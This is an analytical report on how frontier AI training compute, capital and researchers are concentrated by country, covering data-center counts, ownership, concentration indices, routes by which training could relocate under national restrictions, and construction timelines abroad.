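# Geographic concentration of frontier AI compute, researchers and capital, and how quickly each could move

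## What to count and what it means for an input to move

Frontier training means training AI models at or near the largest scale and highest capability of the day. It takes specialised chips, experienced researchers, and large amounts of electricity and money, and a few countries hold most of each. Governments care about this concentration because a country that hosts most of an input can set rules for everyone who uses it there. How much power that gives the country depends on whether the input would stay once the rules changed.

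### What a frontier training run uses

A training run adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until the model does well on its training data. It uses a training cluster, a large set of AI chips, usually at one site, connected by a fast network so they can train a single model. The chips exchange results constantly, so chips scattered across many server rooms do not form one cluster. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a cluster can need hundreds of megawatts, and its heat and sudden swings in demand strain both the building and the grid connection. In practice, "chips" therefore includes a building that can power and cool them.

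Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The research institute Epoch AI also broke down the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Chips, other server parts and networking made up 47–67% of the total, research staff 29–49%, and energy only 2–6%. Those models are old now, and the shares may have shifted. An input can be essential even if it is a small part of the budget. Electricity is cheap compared with chips, but a cluster cannot run without a grid connection.

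Most of the computing used to develop a new model happens before its final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, roughly 10% of it on the final runs of released models. It puts the share at about 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A rule on "training" therefore has to specify whether it covers all of this computing or only the final run.

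Serving, also called inference, means running a finished model to answer customers' requests. It goes on around the clock at many sites. Distance matters more for serving than for training because a user far from the data center waits longer for a reply, as the World Bank's *Compute* points out. No user is waiting for a reply during a training run, so a training cluster can sit wherever there is power.

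The same chips can often do both jobs, which makes measurement harder. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs its computing as one shared pool. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of it to serve customers. Other owners of AI chips do no frontier work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five best-supplied frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A country's share of AI chips therefore measures what it could train with, and its share of actual frontier training may be quite different.

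### Choices that change the answer

A country's share of computing depends on whether data centers are counted by host (the country where they stand) or by operator (the company that runs them, which may come from another country). In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the investment value, which the researchers used as a stand-in for computing capacity. They roughly estimate that counting by operator as well as by host raises the US share of world capacity from 54% to about 76%.

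The true figure for Richardson and colleagues' sample could be anywhere from 48% to 84%, because they could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. The developer's nationality is a third one to track. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so a single cluster can have a host in one country, an operator from a second and a user from a third.

A country's share of computing power also depends on whether we count the existing stock or the yearly additions. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, measured in H100-equivalents (one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip), so about two-thirds of the stock at the end of the year was less than a year old. If a country starts such a year with 75% of the stock and receives half of the additions, its share falls to about 58% without any chips moving. The size of the stock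 depends on whether it includes chips that have been sold but not yet installed. Epoch AI counted about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, but only 16 million in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

A count of all data centers doesn't measure frontier AI compute, because most of them store files and run websites. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes an Oxford study that counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centers). Of these, 132 had AI chips. They were spread across 33 countries, only 24 of which had infrastructure for training. In the World Bank figures, the US share ranges from 26% of co-location data centers (buildings that rent space to many companies) to about half of the capacity of the top 500 supercomputers, depending on what is counted.

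The OECD has a method for mapping AI chips by physical location, but it covers only public cloud services, so it misses clusters that companies build for their own use. Its list of chip models runs from Nvidia's recent B300 back to the Tesla M40, which is of no use for frontier training today. Converting all the chips to H100-equivalents accounts for differences in computing power but doesn't show which chips share a network.

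The same problem is worse for researchers. A count of everyone who publishes on AI or has "machine learning" in their job title includes a great many people who have never worked on a frontier model. Far fewer people have, and employers do not publish lists of them. A country could have a large share of AI researchers in the broad sense and almost none of those with frontier experience. The broad count helps estimate how many people could learn frontier work over several years, while the narrow count helps estimate how many could do it next month.

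### Two measures of concentration

The simplest summary is the top-country share: the fraction of an input that the leading country holds. It is easy to read, but it ignores everyone else. The Herfindahl index takes in all countries by squaring each share and adding up the squares:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is country $i$'s share, as a fraction, and $n$ is the number of countries. Squaring the shares gives large holders extra weight. The index is near 0 when many countries hold small, even shares and equals 1 when one country holds everything. Some users enter the shares as percentages, which makes the maximum 10,000.

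Take an invented world of three countries in which A hosts 50% of the AI chips, B 30% and C 20%. The top-country share is 50%, and

$$H = 0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$$

Suppose that companies from A operate half of the chips in B and half of those in C. Counted by operator, the shares become 75%, 15% and 10%, and $H$ rises to 0.595, although no chips have moved. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of countries with equal shares, which is about 2.6 by location and 1.7 by operator.

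A high index does not always mean the leader is hard to replace. If two countries hold 50% each, $H$ is 0.5. If one holds 50% and ten others hold 5% each, $H$ is 0.275. Yet the leader may be in a stronger position in the second case, because each rival has only a tenth of its capacity. Neither measure indicates how fast the shares could change.

### Four ways to leave

If a country restricts frontier training, the activity can leave by relocation, redirection, remote use or substitution, and each is limited by something different.

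Relocation is the literal kind of movement, in which an existing asset, firm or person moves to another country. Chips can be flown there, but the building and its grid connection can't be moved, so moving hardware only helps if a powered site with spare capacity is available at the destination. A firm's ability to relocate is limited by its researchers, who have to be willing to go and need permission to work in the new country.

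Redirection leaves what already exists in place and sends new chips, money or recruits elsewhere. It is limited mainly by the supply of powered sites abroad and how long they take to build. In *Data center diaspora*, Sunnucks describes early signs of it after the US midterm elections of November 2026, in which several winning candidates had campaigned for moratoriums on new data centers. Alphabet announced a $15 billion data center push in Malaysia the day after the vote, but a plan of that size takes longer than a day to draw up, so the election is very unlikely to have caused it. One consultant in the article called the trend "diversification, not an exodus." Another expected training to go abroad more readily than serving, which is opinion but fits the point about distance above.

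With remote use, the firm and its staff stay at home and run their work on computers abroad, so nothing has to move. The World Bank calls computing "highly tradable across borders", and this is true of ordinary cloud services. Frontier training is harder because the developer needs a very large cluster that someone else has already built and is willing to give up. Epoch AI reports one such deal, in which Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a rival's data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That deal was inside the United States. Remote use for frontier training depends on how many similar clusters exist in other countries.

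Substitution means that developers already working abroad take over the activity, so nobody has to move. It is limited mainly by know-how, and therefore by experienced researchers, and almost as much by chips. Followers have an advantage because they can skip experiments that the leaders have already run. If they do skip them, they should use a larger share of their research compute on final training runs than the leaders do. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not, but with only three companies in their sample, they called the evidence inconclusive. Followers also need somebody at the frontier to learn from, so a restriction that stopped the leaders might slow the followers too.

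### How the form of a rule decides which way matters

International law recognises several grounds for state authority, and Richardson and colleagues set out the two that matter most here. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that occurs on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. Several states can therefore claim authority over the same data center at once. Whether a claim leads to control depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

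| Way of leaving | Ban on training inside the territory | Ban on training by the country's own companies, anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation | Open | Open only if the firm changes nationality or its staff join a foreign one |
| Redirection | Open | Closed to the country's companies; open to foreign investors and developers |
| Remote use | Open | Closed |
| Substitution | Open | Open |

If a ban applies only within a country's borders, remote use is likely to matter first, because a developer who can find a cluster abroad does not have to relocate its staff. The government could try to block this by also banning people on its soil from directing training runs elsewhere, but that rule is wider and harder to police. If the ban applies to the company wherever it operates, renting abroad no longer helps. The remaining routes are for researchers to leave the firm, for the firm to become foreign,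 or for foreign developers to fill the gap.

Two American measures from November 2026 show how much a measure's effect depends on its design. President Trump said that US companies which build data centers abroad would face "a tremendous tax". This would be a nationality rule aimed at redirection. It was only a threat, and Daly and Cooper (2026) reported in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* that he gave no details of enforcement and had not yet told his own officials. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) argued that such a rule could speed up home-grown AI in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which would be a step toward substitution. But the Gulf's largest projects depend on American partners and chips, so the US government would still have leverage over them.

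The other measure, which did take effect, concerns remote use. Chinese firms had been renting computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia that run on US chips barred from export to China. Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas* reports that data centers anywhere in the world now need a US license to supply large volumes of computing on such chips to companies headquartered in China. The rule applies because of the chips, even if neither the data center nor its customer is American. The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026) instead describes a license for chips on their way to such data centers. If that version is right, chips already in place might escape the rule.

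How long companies expect a restriction to last also matters, and this may differ from the length the government announces. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, and it cannot exit most of its large contracts unless the supplier fails to deliver or breaks the terms. During a ban of a few months, such a company would have to keep paying for its chips at home. It could use them to serve customers, whose demand already exceeds what it can supply, and wait. If it expected the ban to last for years, it would have reason to sign its next contracts abroad.

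Someone judging a restriction needs to know how concentrated each input is, how soon it could move, what share of it could move, and what a developer would lose by moving it. The share means little without a date, because it grows from almost none within a week to almost all within twenty years. Besides spending money, the developer may end up with a smaller cluster or without half of its researchers.

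## Where the training clusters are and who controls them

Nobody keeps a public register of training clusters, so every country's share is an estimate based on whatever information researchers could find. The most familiar estimate, from Epoch AI in May 2025, put about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China. Germany, Japan and France, which were all once important in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares of the remaining tenth.

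### How Epoch AI found the clusters

The data behind that split come from *AI Supercomputers* by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025). They ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" (GPUs, graphics processing units, are the most common kind of AI chip), then used a language model to extract the names of possible clusters from the articles. They added entries from public supercomputer lists and GPU rental marketplaces, and searched by hand for each candidate's chip type, number of chips, owner, location and starting date. If the owner had not reported a cluster's performance, they estimated it by multiplying the number of chips by the performance of one chip.

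The resulting database lists more than 500 clusters. Each entry has a status (operating, planned or decommissioned) and a rating of how likely the cluster is to exist roughly as described.

Coverage is the main weakness. The researchers estimated that the database held only 10–20% of the world's AI cluster performance in March 2025. They believed the distribution was still broadly representative, and the three-quarters figure rests almost entirely on that belief. Suppose the database covered 15% of world capacity, and the United States had three-quarters of that part but only half of everything nobody found. The true US share would then be:

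$$0.15 \times 75\% + 0.85 \times 50\% \approx 54\%$$

The sample can't rule out that the hidden part looks like this, though there is no particular reason to think it does. The hidden part might be lopsided because, for example, American companies often want investors to hear about their new clusters, while a Chinese company with smuggled chips doesn't want to publicize its own.

The Chinese entries are also hard to check. Pilz and colleagues protect their sources by publishing these entries without names or links and rounding values to one significant figure, so a cluster of 14,900 chips would appear as 10,000. The rounding errors partly cancel out over many entries, but without names an outsider cannot tell whether two entries describe the same cluster. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, the current version of the database, still lists Chinese systems this way.

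The split is also becoming outdated. The world's stock of computing power tripled during 2025, and if it grew at a steady pace, about half of what existed at the end of the year was added after the May count.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a newer estimate for China, using a different method. It adds up the chips by source: about 460,000 H100-equivalents bought legally from foreign companies, 452,000 smuggled in and 904,000 made by Chinese companies. That comes to 1.8 million inside China, or 9% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Adding up all the low estimates gives 6%, and all the high ones 15%, so Epoch AI's 15% is at the top of the range. Either China's share has fallen since May 2025 or the cluster database overstated it.

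Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China are very uncertain. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news broke of an alleged $2.6 billion scheme to sell Nvidia chips there.

### Looking for buildings instead

Epoch AI has since started a second survey, which looks for the data centers themselves. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts find a site through news, company announcements or satellite images and then work out how much computing it holds. A modern AI data center gives off so much heat that its cooling equipment usually stands outside, where a satellite can see it. The analysts count the cooling units, estimate the capacity of each from its size and its fans, and convert the total into IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment:

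$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. Dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power, then gives the number of chips. If they do not know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier. Finally, they convert the chip counts to H100-equivalents.

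At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI's analysts counted seven cooling towers and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit document. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The cooling method does not work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

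Epoch AI's survey has grown quickly from its first 13 sites, all in the United States, which *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put at about 15% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a September 2026 update that covered 86 sites and 44%. By 6 November the estimate was 45%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. Even the low end of that range is well above what the older database covered.

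The new survey can't replace the old country shares because it started in the United States, where permits are easier to find, and still consists mostly of American sites. The sites that Epoch AI listed as operating on 31 March 2026 total about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, with 91% in the United States, 6% in Malaysia and less than 3% in China. No other estimate puts China's share that low, and the American share mostly reflects where the analysts looked first.

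The survey is much better at the top end, because the analysts went after the largest sites first. Epoch AI now lists these five as the largest in the world by computing power:

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | Thousand H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475 | 1,184 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019 | 1,237 |
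| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818 | 789 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769 | 1,209 |

All five are in the United States, as is every site that has held the record since August 2024. The largest foreign site in the June 2026 data was DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, with about 280,000 H100-equivalents in April and an expected 490,000 by October, a third of Colossus 2's capacity. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, the largest Chinese one on that list, had about 130,000. Epoch AI says it may have missed a large site abroad, and the largest data center may not be the largest training cluster, because its owner may split it between several jobs. Still, the US share of frontier training compute is probably higher than three-quarters, since the biggest runs need the biggest sites.

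### How much AI computing there is in the world

Calculating a share of AI compute requires a total, and the published totals differ because they date from different times. Epoch AI counted roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered when it launched the new survey in November 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported "more than 15 million" in January 2026, and by May Epoch AI was using 20 million. The stock was tripling every year, and sales data take months to arrive.

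A figure from August 2026 conflicts with the world total Epoch AI published in May. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) cites Epoch AI's survey of more than 60 large data centers, whose combined computing power equals about 12 million H100s, "roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute." That implies a world total of about 44 million H100s, more than twice the May figure.

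Liang's source, Epoch AI, estimated in June that the sites it tracks had 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation on 31 March, or 26% of the 20.2 million sold through 2025. Dividing Liang's 12 million by 27% gives 44 million, but this is not a world total, because the 12 million includes data centers that were still under construction and the 27% is a share of deployed computing. If sales kept up their 2025 pace and installation took a quarter, about 27 million H100-equivalents would have been running by July, well below 44 million.

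There are two rough ways to estimate the world total for November 2026. Extending the 2025 growth rate gives about 39 million H100-equivalents in operation. The second starts from the 99 sites in the current survey, which have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. At the five largest sites' average ratio of H100-equivalents to power, that would support about 17 million H100-equivalents. If the survey covers 45% of the world total, the total is about 38 million. The two estimates are close, but that shouldn't inspire much confidence. Older sites have less efficient chips, so 17 million is a little high, and the confidence interval for the survey's coverage alone allows a total anywhere from 22 to 57 million.

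### Why other sources give the United States less

Epoch AI's figure of three-quarters is the highest commonly quoted US share. The financial data company S&P puts the US share of data-center power at 39% and China's at 22%. Wu Hequan, a Chinese telecommunications engineer, puts their shares of computing capacity at 46% and 21%. Synergy Research Group puts the US share at 54%, and the research firm SemiAnalysis gives 56 gigawatts for the United States and 24 for China.

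Since these sources don't use the same world total, it is easier to compare how much each gives the United States for every unit it gives China:

| Source | What it counts | United States | China | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Performance of known AI clusters | about 75% | 15% | 5.0 |
| S&P | Data-center power | 39% | 22% | 1.8 |
| Wu Hequan | Computing capacity | 46% | 21% | 2.2 |
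| SemiAnalysis | Data-center power | 56 GW | 24 GW | 2.3 |
| Synergy | Capacity of hyperscale data centers | 54% | not given | not given |

The figures from S&P, Wu and SemiAnalysis are fairly close, and Epoch AI's is the outlier. Most of the gap probably comes from what each one counts. Data-center power includes ordinary data centers without AI chips, and China has a great many of those. Wu's "computing capacity" probably includes ordinary servers too. Epoch AI counts only clusters of AI chips.

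Differences in chips explain part of the US lead in computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data center in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. It has 170 megawatts of IT power but only about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 476 per megawatt. Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing out of each megawatt. Many Chinese data centers use Nvidia chips, so the gap isn't this large everywhere. If it were, a US lead of 2.3 to 1 in power would become a lead of almost 6 to 1 in computing. China will depend more on domestic chips wherever it can't import better ones, and the domestic supply is small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

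Epoch AI may also be missing many Chinese clusters, which would make its ratio too high. ChinaTalk's chip count puts China's share at 15% at most, which suggests that missing clusters are not the main explanation.

Richardson and colleagues describe Synergy's 54% as the US share of worldwide compute capacity, but the title of Synergy's own release makes clear that the figure is about hyperscale data centers, the very large sites of the big cloud and internet companies. These sites hold most of the AI chips that matter here, but they also handle a huge amount of ordinary cloud storage and web traffic.

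Epoch AI's figure is the best of the five for frontier training, despite its thin coverage, because it is the only one that counts the right thing. I would still treat 54% as a reasonable low case, because it is both Synergy's figure and the result of the earlier calculation when it assumed that only half of the missing part of the sample was American. The power figures are useful instead for identifying which countries have buildings and grid connections that could take AI chips, if those countries could get the chips.

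The choice of source makes a big difference to the Herfindahl index. Epoch AI's shares leave 10% for other countries and Wu's leave 33%. Dividing the remainder equally among ten countries in both cases gives:

$$H_{\text{Epoch}} = 0.75^2 + 0.15^2 + 10 \times 0.01^2 = 0.586$$

$$H_{\text{Wu}} = 0.46^2 + 0.21^2 + 10 \times 0.033^2 = 0.267$$

Epoch AI's figures give an index equivalent to 1.7 countries with equal shares, and Wu's give one equivalent to 3.8. The index depends much less on how the remainder is divided than on which source is used. If a single country held all of Epoch AI's remaining 10%, the index would be 0.595. In Wu's figures, if no other country has a larger share than China, the remainder is most concentrated when one country holds 21% and another holds 12%, which raises the index to 0.314.

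### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five have their headquarters in the United States, so under a rule based on the owner's nationality, the US government could reach at least 71% of that computing power through five companies, wherever the chips are. That share alone puts the Herfindahl index by nationality of owner above 0.5, since 0.71 squared is about 0.504.

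The estimate leaves out some chip makers, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese makers other than Huawei have together sold about 200,000 H100-equivalents. That is 1% of the world total, so including them would hardly change the 71%.

Developers often train on chips they don't own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power, owned or rented, five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025. Its median estimates are about 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The order is uncertain. DeepMind could have been using anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

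The five medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the chips in operation if installation takes one quarter and 51% if it takes two. Epoch AI's earlier guess of "less than half" therefore holds for the shorter delay but not quite for the longer one. All five developers are American companies or belong to one. A US rule on domestic developers would cover all of this use but not the remaining 49–62% of the world's AI chips, which others could in principle use for training.

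Epoch AI's June 2026 list has several sites whose host, owner and user come from different countries or are not publicly known:

| Site | Host country | Chip owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | United States | Fluidstack | Anthropic, G42 |
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | G42 | OpenAI |
| Sines | Portugal | Nscale | Microsoft |
| Batam | Indonesia | Oracle | not identified |
| Nusajaya | Malaysia | not identified | not identified |

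G42, an Emirati company, owns a site in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI will use, and it uses the Lake Mariner site in the United States. If the United States banned training on its own territory, G42 would lose the use of Lake Mariner, while OpenAI could still train in Abu Dhabi once that site opens. If the United States instead banned American companies from training anywhere, OpenAI would have to stop and G42 could continue, though it might still need American chips. Outsiders cannot tell which government has power over the owner or the user of Nusajaya, by far the biggest foreign site on the June list.

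### The study of 775 projects abroad

The main evidence on who operates data centers outside the United States is the study by Richardson and colleagues. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects" and checked the results by hand. Where Perplexity found nothing, they searched Google and industry databases. When they stopped in the third quarter of 2024, they had found 775 projects in 123 countries, worth a reported $360 billion in total.

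A company counted as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it. The results were as follows:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic companies, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 0% |
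| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

US companies run a minority of the projects but most of the expensive ones. Measured by value, they were the only identified operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in 8. Only five countries had both US and Chinese operators. Projects that Chinese companies operated outside China made up just 1% of the total value. According to the paper, foreign companies operated about 53% of the value, but this seems to count Chinese companies in China as foreign. Without them, the figure is 49%.

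The researchers found no operator for 53% of the projects, but these tend to be smaller and make up only 36% of the value. Richardson and colleagues point out that US companies have about 75% of the value for which the operator is known, so their 48% share of the total may be an underestimate. I suspect that the missing operators are less often American than the known ones, because the researchers started from a list of well-known companies that counted as operators by default, subject to a check. The list had ten American companies, twelve Chinese and only four from anywhere else, so the operator of a Microsoft data center in Chile would be easier to identify than that of one run by a local telephone company.

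Asking about "sovereign" projects also probably turns up a lot of government schemes and fewer ordinary commercial ones. Investment value is a rough proxy for computing power, since construction costs vary from country to country and money spent on a general-purpose data center buys no AI chips. The sample mixes existing projects with planned ones, and 12% of the projects already had reported delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks. The sample is also old, since most of the AI chips in the world today were sold after the researchers stopped collecting data.

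Their estimate that the United States could claim authority over 76% of world capacity takes Synergy's 54% and adds 48% of the rest:

$$0.54 + 0.46 \times 0.48 = 0.76$$

This applies a share from a sample of all kinds of projects to what is left over from a count of hyperscale data centers. For frontier training it makes more sense to start from Epoch AI's three-quarters, and to use the 56% for AI projects:

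$$0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.56 = 0.89$$

Between 75% and 100% of capacity is either in the United States or operated by US companies, depending on how much of the foreign capacity US companies operate. Most of that total is capacity located in the United States, so the gaps in the operator data matter less than they seem to. They matter a great deal, however, for predicting what would happen to the foreign quarter, which is where frontier training would have to go if the United States banned it at home.

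### Countries with nothing to regulate

Most countries have no AI chips in the public cloud. The Oxford census lists 33 countries with them, which suggests that the other 160 of the 193 Richardson and colleagues searched have none. Developers could rent training infrastructure in 24 countries, though not necessarily at close to frontier scale.

The census counts countries and cloud regions, so it treats a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. It also leaves out private clusters such as Colossus 2. It therefore can't show a country's share of computing power, but it does give a rough upper limit on how many countries could soon take over cloud-based training without building anything new. Richardson and colleagues criticize an earlier Oxford study, from 2024, for mapping AI chips only by territory. A government may have a cloud region on its soil that is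 run by a company that answers first to the US or Chinese government.

### Three mistakes that are easy to make

Counting planned sites as built produces the largest errors. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* uses Epoch AI's cluster database and gives the United States 39.7 million H100-equivalents, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world at the end of 2025. Planned sites could account for the error, since twelve of the database's planned US clusters add up to 36.6 million on their own. More than half of that is a single rumored Meta campus, which Epoch AI marks as unlikely. Some of the others are successive phases of the same site, and the later phases include the chips of the earlier ones, so adding them up counts those chips twice.

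Plans abroad can also mislead. The database lists a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi at 20 million H100-equivalents in 2030, but Stargate UAE, the first part of that campus, should have 250,000 by December 2026. Forecasts for whole countries deserve the same suspicion. DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026) forecasts US capacity in 2030 at about twice SemiAnalysis's 56 gigawatts. How much of it arrives on schedule will depend heavily on how quickly data centers can get power, which the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* found to matter more than energy costs or tax incentives.

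Estimating a site's computing power from its electrical power can be misleading, even within one country. New Carlisle has about a quarter more IT power than Stargate Abilene but a fifth less computing power, because it uses Amazon's Trainium chips while Abilene uses newer Nvidia ones. The error can be much larger between countries with different access to chips, as at Horinger, where power should roughly double by early 2028 but Epoch AI expects computing power to grow by only about three-quarters.

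The location of chips doesn't establish who controls them, because companies can use chips abroad over the internet. ChinaTalk estimates that China contains the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s, or 9% of the world's AI computing power, and that Chinese companies use about 1.0 million more remotely, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Including these raises China's total to 2.8 million, or 14% of the world's AI computing power. A separate estimate, based on what Chinese developers would need to train and serve their models, came out at nearly the same number.

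The largest uncertainty in the remote part concerns a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses through Oracle. The cluster would count as Malaysian by location, American by operator and Chinese by user.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use these remote chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such a distance. I find this unconvincing for a run inside a single foreign cluster, since the chips exchange their results with each other and very little has to travel back to China. The objection is stronger for a run that combines many small clusters in different countries, but nobody has published how the million H100-equivalents are divided among sites.

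## How long it takes to replace a training cluster abroad

A developer that lost the use of Stargate Abilene or Colossus 2 could not rent a site of the same size outside the United States, so somebody would have to build one. A large data center usually takes two to three and a half years to go from approval to its first running chips, then about another year to fill up. xAI (now SpaceXAI) once had a site running in four months. Most of the difference comes from how a site gets its electricity.

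### The stages and how they overlap

The developer must first find a site, secure a source of power, and get permits for the building and any generators. This stage is hard to time because companies say little in public until they have secured a site. An industry operator told the Carnegie Endowment that developers usually pursue permits at several sites at once, and that outside firms often complete this work and sell the usable sites to large technology companies. A company could skip most of this stage by buying such a site, if the destination has any for sale. France's government has published a list of sites where the land permitting is already done, plus four sites near power stations that could get a grid connection almost immediately.

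Power usually takes longest. The developer waits for a grid connection or installs generators on the site while construction goes on. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out the interior, installing the servers and connecting the network take another 150 days after the roof is on, or longer if the power or cooling is late. The chips arrive near the end so they don't sit idle in an unfinished building. The first hall can start running while builders work on the next.

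Because power and construction overlap, the total time depends on whichever of them is slower:

$$T \approx T_{\text{site}} + \max(T_{\text{power}},\; T_{\text{building}} + T_{\text{fit-out}}) + T_{\text{ramp}}$$

A hypothetical project might need 6 months to find a site, 30 for a grid connection, 14 for the building, 5 for fitting out and 12 to reach full capacity. The developer can build and fit out the data center while waiting for the grid connection, so the project takes 48 months in total. If the developer can get generators in 12 months instead, building and fitting out take longer than getting power, and the total falls to 37 months. Getting the generators in 6 months would save no more time.

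Permitting can overlap with construction too, if the authorities allow it. Amazon's builders in New Carlisle, Indiana, worked while the air quality permits were still pending, and the site had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months.

### Carnegie's model of ten countries

The most useful comparison between countries is the financial model behind the Carnegie paper of June 2026. It covers Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. In the model, a large technology company builds a 100-megawatt data center on empty land in each country, pays for it from its own cash and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips. Each data center is big, but has less than a tenth of the power of Colossus 2.

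The model adds up costs and revenue over twelve years. It assumes that an hour on one chip initially sells for $10 in every country, and that the price falls as newer chips come out. The chips are busy 70% of the time, and the owner replaces them every four years. Later income is discounted by 6% a year, after inflation. At the end, the site is worth eight times its annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The researchers modeled each country twice, once with the site waiting for the grid and once with gas generators powering it until the grid connection was ready, and averaged the results.

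These are the fastest and slowest times from approval to first operation. The last column adds the year that the model allows for reaching full capacity:

| Country | Months to first operation | Months to full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22 | 34 |
| United States | 24 | 36 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 46 |
| South Korea | 40 | 52 |
| Germany | 42 | 54 |

Most of the other countries fall between two and three years. These figures exclude the search for a site and the early planning.

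The American estimate shows how much these numbers depend on judgment. The researchers started with 23 US sites from Epoch AI's survey and dropped three that had no start date. The rest took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, partly because queues have grown and partly because the survey may overrepresent unusually fast projects. The table gives the midpoint, 24 months, which is six months above their estimate for on-site power and six months below their estimate for grid power.

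The evidence is thinner outside the United States. India's 39 months for a grid-powered site rests mainly on two projects by one company, and the UAE's 22 months on a single campus that is still under construction. The Carnegie Endowment rates its confidence as moderate to high for the United States and moderate to low for the other countries. The UAE's two-month lead is therefore too small to mean much, but the 18-month gap between the United States and Germany is probably real.

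The start date is also a little imprecise. The count is supposed to begin when a project has its major permits and a confirmed source of power, but the researchers often had to use the date of the public announcement or the start of construction, because those were the dates they could find.

### What a delay costs

The model's main result is that a one-year delay costs the American site $543 million of its roughly $10 billion total value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, losing the usual state tax breaks would cost $338 million, and a moderate tariff on servers would cost $172 million. On these numbers, a company should be willing to pay double for electricity if that lets it open a year earlier.

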